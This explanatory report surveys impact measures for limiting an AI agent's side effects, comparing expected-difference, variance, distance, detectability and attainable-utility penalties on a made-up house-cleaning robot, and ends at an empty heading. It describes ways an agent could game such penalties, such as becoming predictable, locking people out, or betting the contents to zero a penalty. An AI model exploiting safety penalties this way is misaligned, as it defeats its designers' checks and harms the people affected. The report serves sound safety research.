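# Impact measures: limiting an agent's influence, and how they relate to expected utility

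## What an impact measure is, and the terms needed to define one

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an agent's behaviour changes the world, compared with some reference course of events. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, from a cleaning robot in a simulated office to a hypothetical superintelligent AI. AI safety researchers want to subtract this number from the score the agent tries to maximize, so that the agent gains by doing its task and loses by changing other things. The idea dates from about 2012, and most work since then has tried to find a measure that stays accurate when a capable agent tries hard to keep it small.

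An impact measure addresses the problem that a goal usually covers one thing and leaves out the rest. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses the goals "make paperclips", "filter spam" and "cure this person's cancer" as examples. A weak system pursues these roughly as its designers intended, because it can't do much else. A very powerful one could seize the Earth's resources for paperclip factories, shut down the internet to stop spam, or kill the patient to eliminate her cancer cells. This could happen without malice or a misreading of the goal, because the goal gives no weight to the internet or the patient's life, and a strong enough optimiser will sacrifice them for any gain.

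*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a household example of the same thing. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Its designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could still damage the electrical sockets, the walls, or something else nobody thought of. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change that the agent causes but its goal does not call for.

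One response is to add safety clauses to the goal. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the list has to grow with the agent's power, to include clauses such as don't kill anyone, don't cause deaths inadvertently, don't imprison anyone, and don't reduce people's happiness or their sense of liberty. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that such a list has no natural end because which features of the world matter is a question about human values, with no short answer. "Change little beyond what the task needs" might have a much simpler core than "change nothing that people care about", which would make it easier to write down or to teach.

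Amodei and colleagues give two further reasons for addressing side effects in general. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a solution for one task might carry over to others. People have also arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make it worse than better.

### Utilities, policies and values

A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the goal favours. If an action can lead to several outcomes, its *expected utility* is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

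E[u] = Σ p(o) · u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

An action that yields utility 6 with probability one third, and 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 2. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between that action and one that is certain to yield 2.

Much of the later work models the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the chosen action. It usually also has a reward r for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

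A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The *value function* V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards the agent collects from state s under a given policy, and V*(s) is that sum under the best possible policy. The *Q-value* Q*(s, a) is the expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the best possible policy afterwards.

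Many definitions also need a *do-nothing action*, written ∅. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, gives the example of an AI that outputs an empty string. Designers have to choose which action gets this label, and stopping is not always passive. Amodei and colleagues point to a robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box.

### The penalised goal

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's whole goal as

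U = u − μR

Here u is the task utility, R is the impact measure (also called the penalty function), and μ is the *penalty weight*, which sets how much impact counts against the task. In this report, the *impact penalty* is the product μR. To define R, a designer must choose a *baseline*, the state or course of events to compare the actual world with, and a *deviation measure*, the rule for calculating how far the actual world is from the baseline. Choosing μ is also hard, because the agent stays idle if μ is too large and is unrestrained if it is too small.

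The formula needs a bounded u. If u counts paperclips without limit, a plan that turns a continent into factories has an enormous R but may produce enough paperclips to outweigh the penalty, and raising μ only raises the number needed. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want u to have a maximum that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and they leave R unbounded. Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) had already used an agent of this kind, whose utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat, so more impact after that point increases the penalty without increasing u.

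Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out the consequence in a comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Suppose that u lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent can always do nothing, at no penalty. Doing nothing then gives it a U of at least 0. A plan with an expected penalty above 1 gives it less than 0, however well the plan serves the task, so the agent will never choose such a plan. The remaining problem is to find a measure that gives every disaster an expected penalty above 1, while giving at least one useful plan an expected penalty smaller than its expected u. This problem is much better defined than "make the AI safe", but it is not easy. The argument also depends on the assumption that doing nothing carries no penalty.

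The maximum utility must be easy to approach so that drastic methods gain little over modest ones. Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) gives the example of an AI that gets utility 1 if a second AI, which it programs, builds at least one paperclip, and 0 if it builds none. The second AI might do nothing, with no utility and no impact. It might build a paperclip or two and stop, with a utility close to 1 and an impact close to 0. Or it might reorganise the universe around paperclips, with a utility *very* close to 1 and, if R works, a huge impact. This last option adds only a little more certainty that a paperclip exists, so a moderate penalty can outweigh the gain. If modest methods reached only, say, 0.3, drastic ones could add much more utility.

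### Why most change must not count

Taken literally, "change as little as possible" gives an agent no guidance, because every act changes practically everything. Armstrong's 2012 post uses the example of a plant in his back garden. The plant interacts with the particles around it, those interact with others, and within eight minutes the atoms in the sun are in different positions than if the plant had belonged to another species. Thinking of the wrong name for the plant would also move them. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of the approach. A world in which the AI ran differs physically from one in which it did not, and the difference compounds with time.

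A measure that counts how many particles an action affects would therefore give every action the same enormous score. Subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change their ranking, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. Arbital adds that an AI with a crude model of the world may see only a few causal links from each action, so a penalty on those links will seem to work well in training. If the AI later learns enough physics to see that each action affects everything, the penalty stops making any difference, perhaps when the AI has become too capable to shut down.

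So the measure has to ignore most change. Armstrong and Levinstein look for two properties in the change that should count.

An impact measure should count only *important* differences. It must describe the world coarsely enough to leave out differences such as the atoms that make up the US president sitting slightly to the left of where they would have been, but finely enough to include the AI eliminating all humans.

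It should also be *predictable*. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to call the breakfast a high-impact action, since many other trifles could have swung the election. They therefore compare probabilities in advance. Let X be the event that switches the AI on, ¬X the case where it stays off, and A some important feature of the future. The AI's impact on A is low if P(A | X) is close to P(A | ¬X), whether or not A occurs.

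The order of the steps matters, as Armstrong noted in 2012. Suppose the AI suspects that its activity will move a hurricane but has no idea where. If it estimates the chance of a hurricane at each place with the AI on and with the AI off, and then takes the difference, the two estimates nearly agree and the measured impact is small. If it instead estimates the difference between the two actual futures directly, it already knows that the difference is large, because the hurricane will be in a different place in each.

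Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, objected under the 2012 post that physics is too unstable, and that even the firing of a few transistors has larger and larger effects over time. Christiano answered that the penalty refers to the AI's current beliefs, and that shuffling electrons one way rather than another makes no visible difference to those beliefs. He added that many chaotic systems with plenty of random input settle into the same distribution of outcomes whatever one small disturbance does. He argued, in effect, that nothing a person does today shifts the odds of tomorrow's coin flip by much.

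The answer seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the measure depend on how much the AI can foresee. In the 2013 post Armstrong counted this as a safety feature, because an AI that turns out cleverer than its makers expected will foresee more consequences, face a larger penalty, and be more inclined to do nothing. Arbital raises the worry that, if only foreseeable effects count, the AI could release a poison into the environment without penalty as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Whether it could depends on which facts the measure covers, so predictability and importance have to be settled together. The AI may be unable to predict any particular victim and still predict the number of deaths quite well. A measure that includes the death toll would penalize releasing the poison, but one that counts only the largest change to any single individual might not.

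Naiff and Goel split the definition of low impact into three problems: the baseline, the measure itself, and the world model the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions.

### Where the idea came from

Armstrong published his early posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the first writing on AI alignment appeared. In the 2012 post, he observed that if a superintelligent AI is about to remake the universe, its goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future. But if an AI has little impact, its goal shouldn't matter much, and the world should look much the same with or without it. He suggested several ways to express this mathematically and asked readers whether suitable tools already existed.

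The February 2013 post worked one of them out in a deliberately unrealistic setting, with a paperclip in a box, a bomb due to destroy the contents, and a cloud of chaotic antimatter around the box. The antimatter was there to blur the traces of small changes, not to contain the AI, which Armstrong assumed could escape if that served its goal. In November 2013, Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* tried a different test. It counted the AI's impact as tiny if a much smarter version of the AI, with noisy data on every particle in a slice of the world fifty years later, could not tell whether the original had ever existed. That post also combined a task utility between 0 and 1 with a weighted penalty, much as the later formula does.

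By then the idea was also called "domesticity", a name that Armstrong's February post attributes to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, who used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, explains domesticity as giving an AI goals that limit the range of things it wants to interfere with. Domesticity is a form of what Bostrom calls motivation selection, which shapes what an AI aims at. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) describes the alternative, capability control, which limits what an AI can do whatever its aims. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 14* was surprised that Bostrom expected domesticity to be easier to achieve than specifying human values directly.

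Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein gathered the ideas into their 2015 paper, which Armstrong announced on the Alignment Forum in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). Between those dates, Amodei and colleagues brought the problem to a different audience. They credited Armstrong's 2012 post but wrote about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and about accidents with ordinary machines. They called the penalty an "impact regularizer", after the terms that machine-learning researchers add to an objective to discourage unwanted solutions. They wrote that the agent should still be free to act, but that it should either prefer ways of reaching its goal that have few side effects or have a limited budget of impact. Researchers could now try the idea on small simulated agents without waiting for a superintelligence.

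### Four plans for one robot

A small made-up example lets us compare different measures on the same numbers. A robot must clean a house, and u is its task utility. The value of the house's contents is v, which u does not include.

The robot has four plans. Under *Wait* it stands still. Under *Careful* it cleans around the furniture and breaks one or two things. Under *Fast* it throws everything out and so cleans very quickly. Under *Gamble* it also empties the house, but it bets the contents on a fair coin toss and comes back with either twice their value or nothing.

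| Plan | Task utility u | Value of contents v | Expected task utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gamble | 10 | 20 or 0, with probability ½ each | 10 |

The coin doesn't affect how clean the house is, so Gamble's task utility is 10 however it lands. A robot that maximises only expected task utility will choose Fast or Gamble and is indifferent between them. It will reject Careful, which most owners would want, because Careful scores two points lower on cleanliness.

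## Measuring influence on one outcome: expected change, variance and distance

The simplest impact measures use a single numerical outcome. In the house example this is v, the value of the contents, which stays at 10 if the robot waits. A plan can lead to several values of v with different probabilities, and there are different ways to turn these into one score for how much the plan changes v. The choice greatly affects what the robot does.

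### Three scores for the four plans

An *expected-difference measure* is the gap between the average of v under the plan and its average under the baseline, which here is Wait:

D = |E[v | plan] − E[v | Wait]|

A *variance measure* uses the spread of v around its own average, Var(v) = E[(v − E[v])²]. An *outcome-distance measure* fixes one baseline outcome b, here b = 10, and averages the distance between v and b, E|v − b|. The measure can also square each distance before averaging.

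| Plan | Expected difference | Variance | Expected distance from 10 | Expected squared distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Gamble | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Gamble leaves contents worth 20 or 0, which average to 10, so its expected difference is the same as for standing still. Fast always destroys everything, so the variance of its outcome is zero.

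We can penalise influence by subtracting a score, multiplied by a weight μ, from the task utility. With the expected difference, the plans get 0, 8 − μ, 10 − 10μ and 10, so the robot picks Gamble at every positive weight. With the variance, they get 0, 8, 10 and 10 − 100μ, so it picks Fast at every positive weight. Raising μ doesn't help in either case, because the winning plan's penalty is zero. Without a penalty, the robot is indifferent between Fast and Gamble, so these two penalties only break the tie. With the expected distance and a weight of 1, the plans get 0, 7, 0 and 0, and the robot cleans carefully.

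A short identity explains the pattern. For any fixed b,

E[(v − b)²] = (E[v] − b)² + Var(v)

We can derive it by writing v − b as (v − E[v]) + (E[v] − b), squaring the sum and taking the expectation. The cross term is zero because v − E[v] averages to zero. The expected squared distance is therefore the squared expected difference plus the variance. For Fast this is 100 + 0, and for Gamble it is 0 + 100. A designer who uses only the expected difference or only the variance leaves out the other term.

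The plain distance doesn't split as neatly, but it is never smaller than the expected difference, and the two are equal whenever every possible value of v lies on the same side of b. So a plan that can only lose value gets the same score from both. The expected difference is too low only when a possible gain offsets a possible loss, as in Gamble, where it is zero.

Variance and distance have another fault when v changes for reasons unrelated to the robot. Suppose the family's ordinary life leaves the contents worth 8 or 12, with equal probability, if the robot waits. A robot that locks the family out and keeps v at exactly 10 lowers the variance from 4 to 0 and the expected distance from 2 to 0, so it gets a better score than a robot that does nothing. The expected difference is zero either way, so penalizing it doesn't discourage the lockout. Drawing b at random from what could have happened,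 independently of v, doesn't help much, because the expected squared distance then also includes the variance of b, and Wait scores 4 + 4 = 8 for doing nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider comparing the two distributions, with the AI on and with it off, through features such as their means, variances and peaks. They reason that the future is normally spread over many possibilities, and that a powerful AI pursuing a goal would concentrate it on a few. In the family example, the *change* in variance is 4 for the lockout and zero for waiting, so a penalty on that change would count against the lockout. They warn that an AI might still optimise the future for its goal while keeping the statistics ordinary-looking.

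"Linear measure of impact" does not seem to be an established term, but it could mean either of two things. A measure is linear in probability if its value for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its values for the outcomes. The expected distance has this property. If the baseline is 10, the expected distance is 10 for a certain outcome of 20, for a certain outcome of 0, and for a fair coin toss between them. The expected difference is 10 for each certain outcome but 0 for the coin toss, and the variance is 0 for each certain outcome but 100 for the coin toss, so neither is linear in probability. Linearity in probability affects whether the penalised goal is still an expected utility. A penalty can also be linear in size, meaning it doubles when the change doubles. The distance is linear in size, but squaring it removes this property and makes the penalty relatively mild for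 one broken cup and severe for an empty house.

### Expected differences for many utilities

The trouble with Gamble came from looking only at the average of v. Armstrong and Levinstein use expected differences too, but many of them at once. They start from the idea that, if an AI has a high impact, then learning whether someone switched it on tells you much more about the future than a typical fact would. With X again standing for the event that switches it on, the importance of X to a utility v is |E(v | X) − E(v | ¬X)|, the same gap as before with "the AI stays off" as the baseline. The penalty is the largest such gap across a large set 𝒰 of utilities and a large set ℱ of background facts:

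R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|, over every u′ in 𝒰 and every S ⊂ ℱ

The set 𝒰 should contain roughly everything people may care about. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, could pick out a class of utilities likely to include the real human ones, and that designers should then add a variety of others in case something was overlooked. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude utilities that refer directly to X, because a utility equal to 1 if the AI was on and 0 if it was off would have the largest possible gap whatever the AI did.

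This version can give Gamble a high score in two ways. First, if 𝒰 includes a utility that is 1 when the contents are exactly as the owner left them and 0 otherwise, its expected value is 1 under Wait and 0 under Gamble. Second, suppose that somebody tosses the coin whatever the robot does, and that ℱ includes the background fact that it lands heads. Given heads, v is 20 under Gamble and 10 under Wait. The gap is 10 because the loss on tails no longer cancels the gain on heads.

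The breakfast that happens to swing an election should count as low impact. The election was going to be a toss-up anyway, so every utility that depends on the winner has about the same expected value with or without the breakfast. In Gamble, the coin is as hard to predict as the voter, but the furniture was safe before the robot bet it. A wide enough set of utilities separates the two cases, which the average of v alone can't do.

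The background facts are harder to choose. Suppose ℱ includes the facts that the other votes are tied and that this voter will choose Alice if he eats apricots and Bob if he eats biscuits. Given those facts, his breakfast decides the election, and R is large. Armstrong and Levinstein allow these facts because they require only that ℱ be compatible with both X and ¬X. So if ℱ is detailed enough to determine how a coin will land, it may also make harmless accidents count as high-impact actions. Armstrong and Levinstein don't explain how to choose facts that avoid this.

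R also depends on what "given X" means. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but note that someone interested in what X causes, rather than what it is evidence for, might prefer a counterfactual comparison. For example, if an owner runs the robot only when guests are coming, then the robot running is evidence of broken glasses even if the robot never breaks one.

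Without the absolute value signs, the causal version of the expected difference is what statisticians call the average causal effect. It is the expected outcome when someone sets a variable to 1, minus the expected outcome when someone sets it to 0. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, argue that this is a poor guide to influence because it measures one change in isolation and leaves out what people may do next. In their example, an outcome happens only if two variables both equal 1, and both are almost certain to be 0. Changing either one alone has almost no effect, but changing both guarantees the outcome. If a designer scores an agent's actions one at a time, the agent gets almost no penalty for the first change, and nearly the whole effect is attributed to the second.

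Their alternative, *influence power*, assumes good decisions at every later step. It is the best chance of success that someone can reach after setting a variable, minus the average best chance if the variable takes its natural value. In one of their examples, a skin test for a drug allergy does nothing to cure the patient, so its average causal effect on recovery is zero, but the result helps the doctor decide whether to give the drug. Always testing gives a 0.68 chance of recovery, while leaving the test to chance, so that it happens in one case out of ten, gives 0.518. The test therefore has an influence power of 0.162.

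The reverse can also happen. In another of their examples, a variable has an average causal effect of 0.64 but no influence power, because it works through a second variable that the decision-maker can set directly. Tao and colleagues aim to find actions that work, not to restrain an agent, but the skin test is a problem for impact measures too. An agent that only gathers information may leave the expected value of v unchanged, and so incur no penalty, while becoming much better able to change v later.

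### Impact as a change in what someone can attain

Another approach considers what someone can achieve from their current position. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, takes this approach in *Attainable Utility Theory*. In a reply to readers there, he asserts that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. On this account, impact depends on a person's goals, so the same event can be a disaster for one person and have no impact on another.

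A reader objected that when a taxi customer names a destination, it changes everything the driver does for the next half hour, which sounds like an impact. Turner replied that if the driver doesn't mind where he goes, he has learned a fact but his prospects are the same. Turner was measuring the change in expected success, rather than how much the driver's plans changed or how much information the address contained, as the reader was.

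Another reader described a distant planet with just enough joy and suffering for the two to cancel out in our moral view. If we learn that it has blown up, neither our expected utility nor what we should do changes, but the reader thought the news still felt like a big deal. Turner said it didn't feel that way to him. The example has the same structure as Gamble, in that a large good and a large bad cancel, so a measure based on the total gives zero.

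Turner's account has a surprising consequence for an agent that already acts optimally on correct beliefs. Let V be the utility such an agent expects now, and let V(o) be what it will expect after observing o. Then

V = Σ p(o) · V(o), summed over the possible observations o

because V already includes the best response to each thing it might observe. The average change, Σ p(o) · (V(o) − V), must be zero. Good news and bad news both remain possible, but the agent can't expect its prospects to improve or get worse overall. (V has to include utility already collected. If it covers only the future, it falls as the agent collects what it was expecting.) The beliefs have to be correct, or the probabilities in the sum won't match how often the news really arrives. Someone who overlooks good options can also gain on average, when the news is that a better plan exists.

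So it would be useless to penalise such an agent for the expected change in its own prospects, measured against what it expected a moment earlier, because the penalty would be zero whatever it planned to do. One solution is to compare the agent's prospects with those it would have had after doing nothing. Another is to use utilities that the agent isn't pursuing, since working towards one goal can easily make others harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner had already proposed, combines the two.

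Another option is to measure the size of the changes and ignore their direction. Suppose a raffle ticket is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, so its expected value is 10. The draw will change this value by +10 or −10. The average change is zero, but the average *squared* change is 100, which is the variance of the prize.

### How much of the variance one action explains

*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a LessWrong post by midco, builds a measure from changes like these. The measure is meant for analysing games with several players, not for restraining an AI, and midco describes the results as unreviewed. But it does provide a way to divide the variance of one outcome among everyone who affected it, a problem that arises with any variance measure.

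The post describes a game as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has arrows coming from the variables that directly determine its probabilities. Here we can read these as its direct causes. Let O be the outcome. The IMPACT of a variable A is the change in the expected outcome when we learn the value of A, if we already know A's direct causes:

I(A) = E[O | A and its direct causes] − E[O | the direct causes of A]

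This is a random quantity, positive for some values of A and negative for others, and its average is zero. Its variance measures how large the changes tend to be.

In midco's first game, n players each flip a fair coin, and everybody's reward is the number of heads. Each coin raises the expected number of heads by ½ if it lands heads and lowers it by ½ if it lands tails, so the variance of its IMPACT is ¼. The variances for all n coins add up to n/4, which is also the variance of the number of heads.

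In another game the players win if the number of heads is odd. With two or more players, the chance of winning is ½ whichever way any one coin lands, because the other coins are equally likely to produce an odd or an even number of heads. Every coin therefore has an IMPACT of zero, even though the coins together completely determine the result, which has a variance of ¼ (counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0).

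A third game shows why the definition includes direct causes. A referee flips a coin, all n players shout the result, and everybody wins if it's heads. Once we take the coin as given, a player's shout adds no information about the outcome, so each player gets a variance of zero and the coin gets the full ¼. If we didn't take the coin as given, each player would also get ¼, because a win always follows a shout of "heads". Shouting would seem to cause the win, and the variances would add up to more than the outcome's total of ¼.

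The post's main result is that the variances of all the IMPACTs can never add up to more than the variance of the outcome:

Σ Var(I(A)) ≤ Var(O), summed over all variables A

In this sense, one player's share of influence limits what is left for the others. In the proof, we learn the variables' values one at a time, causes before effects. Each new value changes the expected outcome, and these changes add up to the difference between the final outcome and its original expectation. The changes are uncorrelated because later changes average zero whatever we learned earlier, so their variances add up to exactly Var(O). A variable's IMPACT is the change from learning its value, averaged over everything not determined by that value and those of its direct causes, and averaging can't increase variance.

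The written proof has a gap at that last step. The definition takes a variable's *direct* causes as given, but the lemma uses all its ancestors, including the causes of its causes. The two versions can give different numbers, because a distant cause may reveal an effect that the direct causes alone do not. The bound still holds for both. In a Bayesian network, once you know a variable's direct causes, the earlier variables add no information about it, which is enough to complete the step with either definition.

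midco sums up the connection to an older measure with the simplification "POWER = E, IMPACT = Var". POWER is, roughly, the reward that a player can expect if it chooses its best action, so it is an expected value. IMPACT looks at how much the reward varies as the player's action varies. midco says that the idea is still far from precise, and the exact relation between the two is a conjecture.

Turner suggested in the comments that a measure of impact for several agents should involve the Shapley value. This rule from cooperative game theory divides a joint result by giving each player the average amount their arrival adds when the players arrive in a random order. midco replied that IMPACT is probably analogous, though it wasn't clear whether the bound would carry over.

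The three games show that IMPACT and the Shapley value are different. Let the worth of a group of variables be the variance in the outcome that they explain together. When the reward is the number of heads, each coin gets ¼ under both rules. When an odd number of heads wins, only the last coin to arrive explains anything, and each coin is last in 1/n of the orders. Its Shapley share is therefore 1/(4n), whereas IMPACT gave it zero. Shapley shares always add up to the full amount, so the bound carries over as an exact equality. The Shapley value is better when the coins matter only in combination, as they do in this second game. But IMPACT handles the referee's game better, because whichever variable arrives first there explains everything, and the Shapley value gives the players the same share as the referee's coin for repeating what it already decided.

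#### Why a fixed action explains nothing

For an action A with no causes in the diagram, the variance of its IMPACT is a familiar quantity from statistics. The law of total variance splits the variance of any outcome into two parts:

Var(O) = Var(E[O | A]) + E[Var(O | A)]

Var(E[O | A]) measures how much the expected outcome varies with the action, and is the part of Var(O) that A explains. E[Var(O | A)] is the average spread that remains once we know A. Dividing Var(E[O | A]) by Var(O) gives A's share of the variance.

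To calculate this share, we must assume a probability for each action. Suppose the robot chooses each of the four plans with equal probability. The average values of v are then 10, 9, 0 and 10, and the variance of these four numbers is about 17.7. The only other source of variance is Gamble's coin, which gives v a variance of 100 when the robot chooses Gamble. That happens a quarter of the time, so the coin contributes 25. The choice of plan therefore explains about 41 percent of the total variance. Different probabilities would give a different percentage, even if the robot and the house stayed the same.

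If the robot chooses a plan with probability q and otherwise waits, the explained variance is q(1 − q)D², where D is the plan's expected difference. For Fast, D is 10, so the explained variance is 25 if the robot chooses Fast half of the time, 0.99 if it does so 1% or 99% of the time, and zero if it always does so, because its action then doesn't vary. This is a serious problem if explained variance is used as a penalty, since the robot could avoid the penalty just by becoming predictable, even if it is certain to empty the house.

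The formula also shows that explained variance can't measure the robot's influence in Gamble. D is zero there, so the robot's choice explains none of the variance at any q. If the robot always gambles, the coin gives v a variance of 100, but none of that is attributed to the decision to bet the furniture. The 100 in the table comes from a different measure, the variance of v after the robot has settled on Gamble, which wrongly gives Fast a zero.

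midco's results on games show the same dependence on which actions the players might take. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, all the actions that a player sometimes chooses give the same expected reward. The player's IMPACT on their own reward is then zero, much as an optimal agent can't expect to improve its own prospects. The reverse doesn't hold. midco imagines rock-paper-scissors with an extra move that wins instantly. Two players who mix evenly between the three ordinary moves have no IMPACT on their own rewards, even though each could win at any time with a move they never play.

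### Detectability and information

Other measures are based on how much evidence the AI leaves behind, and don't assign a value to the outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein compare a low-impact AI to someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If you have a partial description of this person, and all the evidence available today doesn't help you decide whether they existed, they probably had very little impact.

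To turn this into a number, Armstrong and Levinstein adapt Armstrong's 2013 test by having an ideal reasoner search a slice of the future for signs of the AI. The reasoner might detect the AI from all the data in the slice, no matter how careful the AI had been, so the reasoner receives only a random fraction ρ of the data. The measure is the smallest ρ at which the evidence favours "the AI was on" or "the AI was off" by an expected factor of more than ten. The actual AI can't do this calculation, so it estimates the result.

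The amount of data needed depends on how many traces the AI leaves and how clear they are. If each independent trace doubles the odds that the AI was on, four traces raise the odds by more than a factor of ten. If each one raises the odds by 1 percent, it takes 232. An AI that reorganised the world would leave strong traces everywhere, so even a small sample would reveal that it had been on.

The formula as written has the wrong sign for a penalty. The fraction ρ is large when the AI is hard to detect, so subtracting μρ from the goal would reward an AI for being obvious. A designer would have to subtract something like 1 − ρ instead. A penalty on detectability does count against Gamble, because neither a doubled nor an empty house looks like an untouched one. But detectability doesn't measure how important an effect is. A robot that stamped the date on every brick in the street would be easy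 to detect and do little harm, while one that quietly destroyed the only copy of a manuscript might leave almost no trace.

The standard way to compare two probability distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q over possible worlds w, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w)), summed over w

and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P considers possible. Armstrong and Levinstein show that this always happens in their set-up. P describes the world with the AI off and Q describes it with the AI on, and a full description of a world includes whether the AI was on. The worlds that P allows therefore have probability zero under Q. An AI that does nothing after somebody switches it on gets the same infinite score as one that conquers the planet, which leaves the penalty with nothing to say about which plan is better.

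Describing the world only by v removes this problem, because an idle robot then gets a divergence of zero. But Careful, Fast and Gamble all still get infinity, since none of them can end with v at exactly 10. Adding random noise to v would make the divergences finite, but they would still compare probabilities without measuring how far 9 or 0 is from 10. Armstrong and Levinstein mention bounded Bregman divergences as alternatives that can't become infinite, but leave open whether any would work.

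*Empowerment* applies information theory to an agent's options. It builds on mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the agent's action, S is a later state of the world, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula resembles the law of total variance, with entropy in place of variance. Like the variance measure, mutual information has the weakness that it needs a probability for each action and is zero if the action is fixed. Empowerment deals with this by using the action probabilities that maximize mutual information. The result measures how precisely the agent *could* control the later state, whatever it actually does.

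A penalty on empowerment would therefore apply to a robot standing motionless next to a detonator, which seems right if the aim is to stop an agent from acquiring dangerous options. But the number of bits is a poor measure of danger. A robot that can either leave the house alone or blow up the street has two distinguishable options, and so one bit of empowerment, while a robot that can sweep dust into any of 1,024 recognisable patterns has ten bits.

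## Checking whether the penalised goal is still an expected utility

An agent that cares only about its task maximises the expected value of its utility u. Once we subtract an impact penalty, the agent may no longer be maximising the expected value of any utility, because the penalty may depend on the whole distribution of possible outcomes rather than on the one that occurs. Such an agent can prefer a coin toss between two options to either option on its own. It can also make a plan and then refuse to carry it out.

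### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility whenever its preferences meet four conditions. The preferences are between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. Three of the conditions require that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences don't run in circles, and that tiny changes in probability don't make them jump. The remaining one, *independence*, is the one that impact penalties tend to break. It requires that if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, then for any third lottery N and any probability p,

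pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N

where pL + (1 − p)N means facing L with probability p and N otherwise. The idea is that if N comes up, it makes no difference whether the alternative was L or M. If N doesn't come up, the agent faces L or M, which it has already ranked.

An expected utility satisfies independence because it is linear in probability:

U(pL + (1 − p)M) = p · U(L) + (1 − p) · U(M)

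The expected utility of a mixture of two plans is a weighted average of the plans' expected utilities, so an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers the mixture to both plans. To test a penalised goal, we can score two plans and a fair coin toss between them. If the coin toss's score isn't the average of the other two, the goal is not an expected utility.

### Testing the three penalties

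We need one more plan for the test, *Double*, which cleans the house as well as Fast does (u = 10) and is certain to leave contents worth 20. A fair coin toss between Fast and Double then has the same outcomes as Gamble, with the same probabilities.

| Penalty subtracted from u | Fast | Double | Coin toss between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected distance from 10, μ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected difference, μ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
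| Variance, μ = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the penalty is the expected distance, the penalised goal is still an expected utility, because E[u] − μE|v − 10| equals E[u − μ|v − 10|], the expected value of a new utility function. The same is true if the penalty is the expected value of the squared distance or of any other function of the outcome. It is also true for one formula in the review by Naiff and Goel, the expected value of the largest gap across a list of features, provided the agent can't influence the baseline.

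The expected difference fails the independence condition. The robot is indifferent between Fast and Double, so independence requires it to stay indifferent if we replace each with an even chance of that plan and an even chance of Fast. The first mixture is just Fast, which scores 0, but the second scores 10. This happens because subtracting an absolute value is the same as taking the smaller of two numbers, here E[u + μ(v − 10)] and E[u − μ(v − 10)]. The first includes a bonus for more furniture, and the second includes a bonus for less. Fast gives 0 and 20, Double gives 20 and 0, and an even chance of each gives 10 and 10, so the smaller number is 0 for either plan alone and 10 for the mixture.

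Armstrong and Levinstein use the largest of many expected gaps, which has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose the set of utilities contains v and a second utility equal to 1 if the contents are untouched and 0 otherwise. Fast and Double each have a largest gap of 10, while the coin toss has a largest gap of only 1, so at μ = 1 the coin toss still scores 9 and the other two score 0. If the second utility runs from 0 to 10 instead, the largest gap is 10 in all three cases and the robot gains nothing by randomising. So whether randomising helps depends on the scale of each utility as well as how many there are.

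Variance fails in the opposite direction. For a mixture of two plans with average outcomes m₁ and m₂,

Var(mixture) = p · Var₁ + (1 − p) · Var₂ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)²

The last term is never negative, so mixing can only raise the penalty above the average. The robot therefore never strictly prefers to randomise, but it prefers either of two equally good plans to a coin toss between them, which also violates independence.

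### What the robot does after the coin lands

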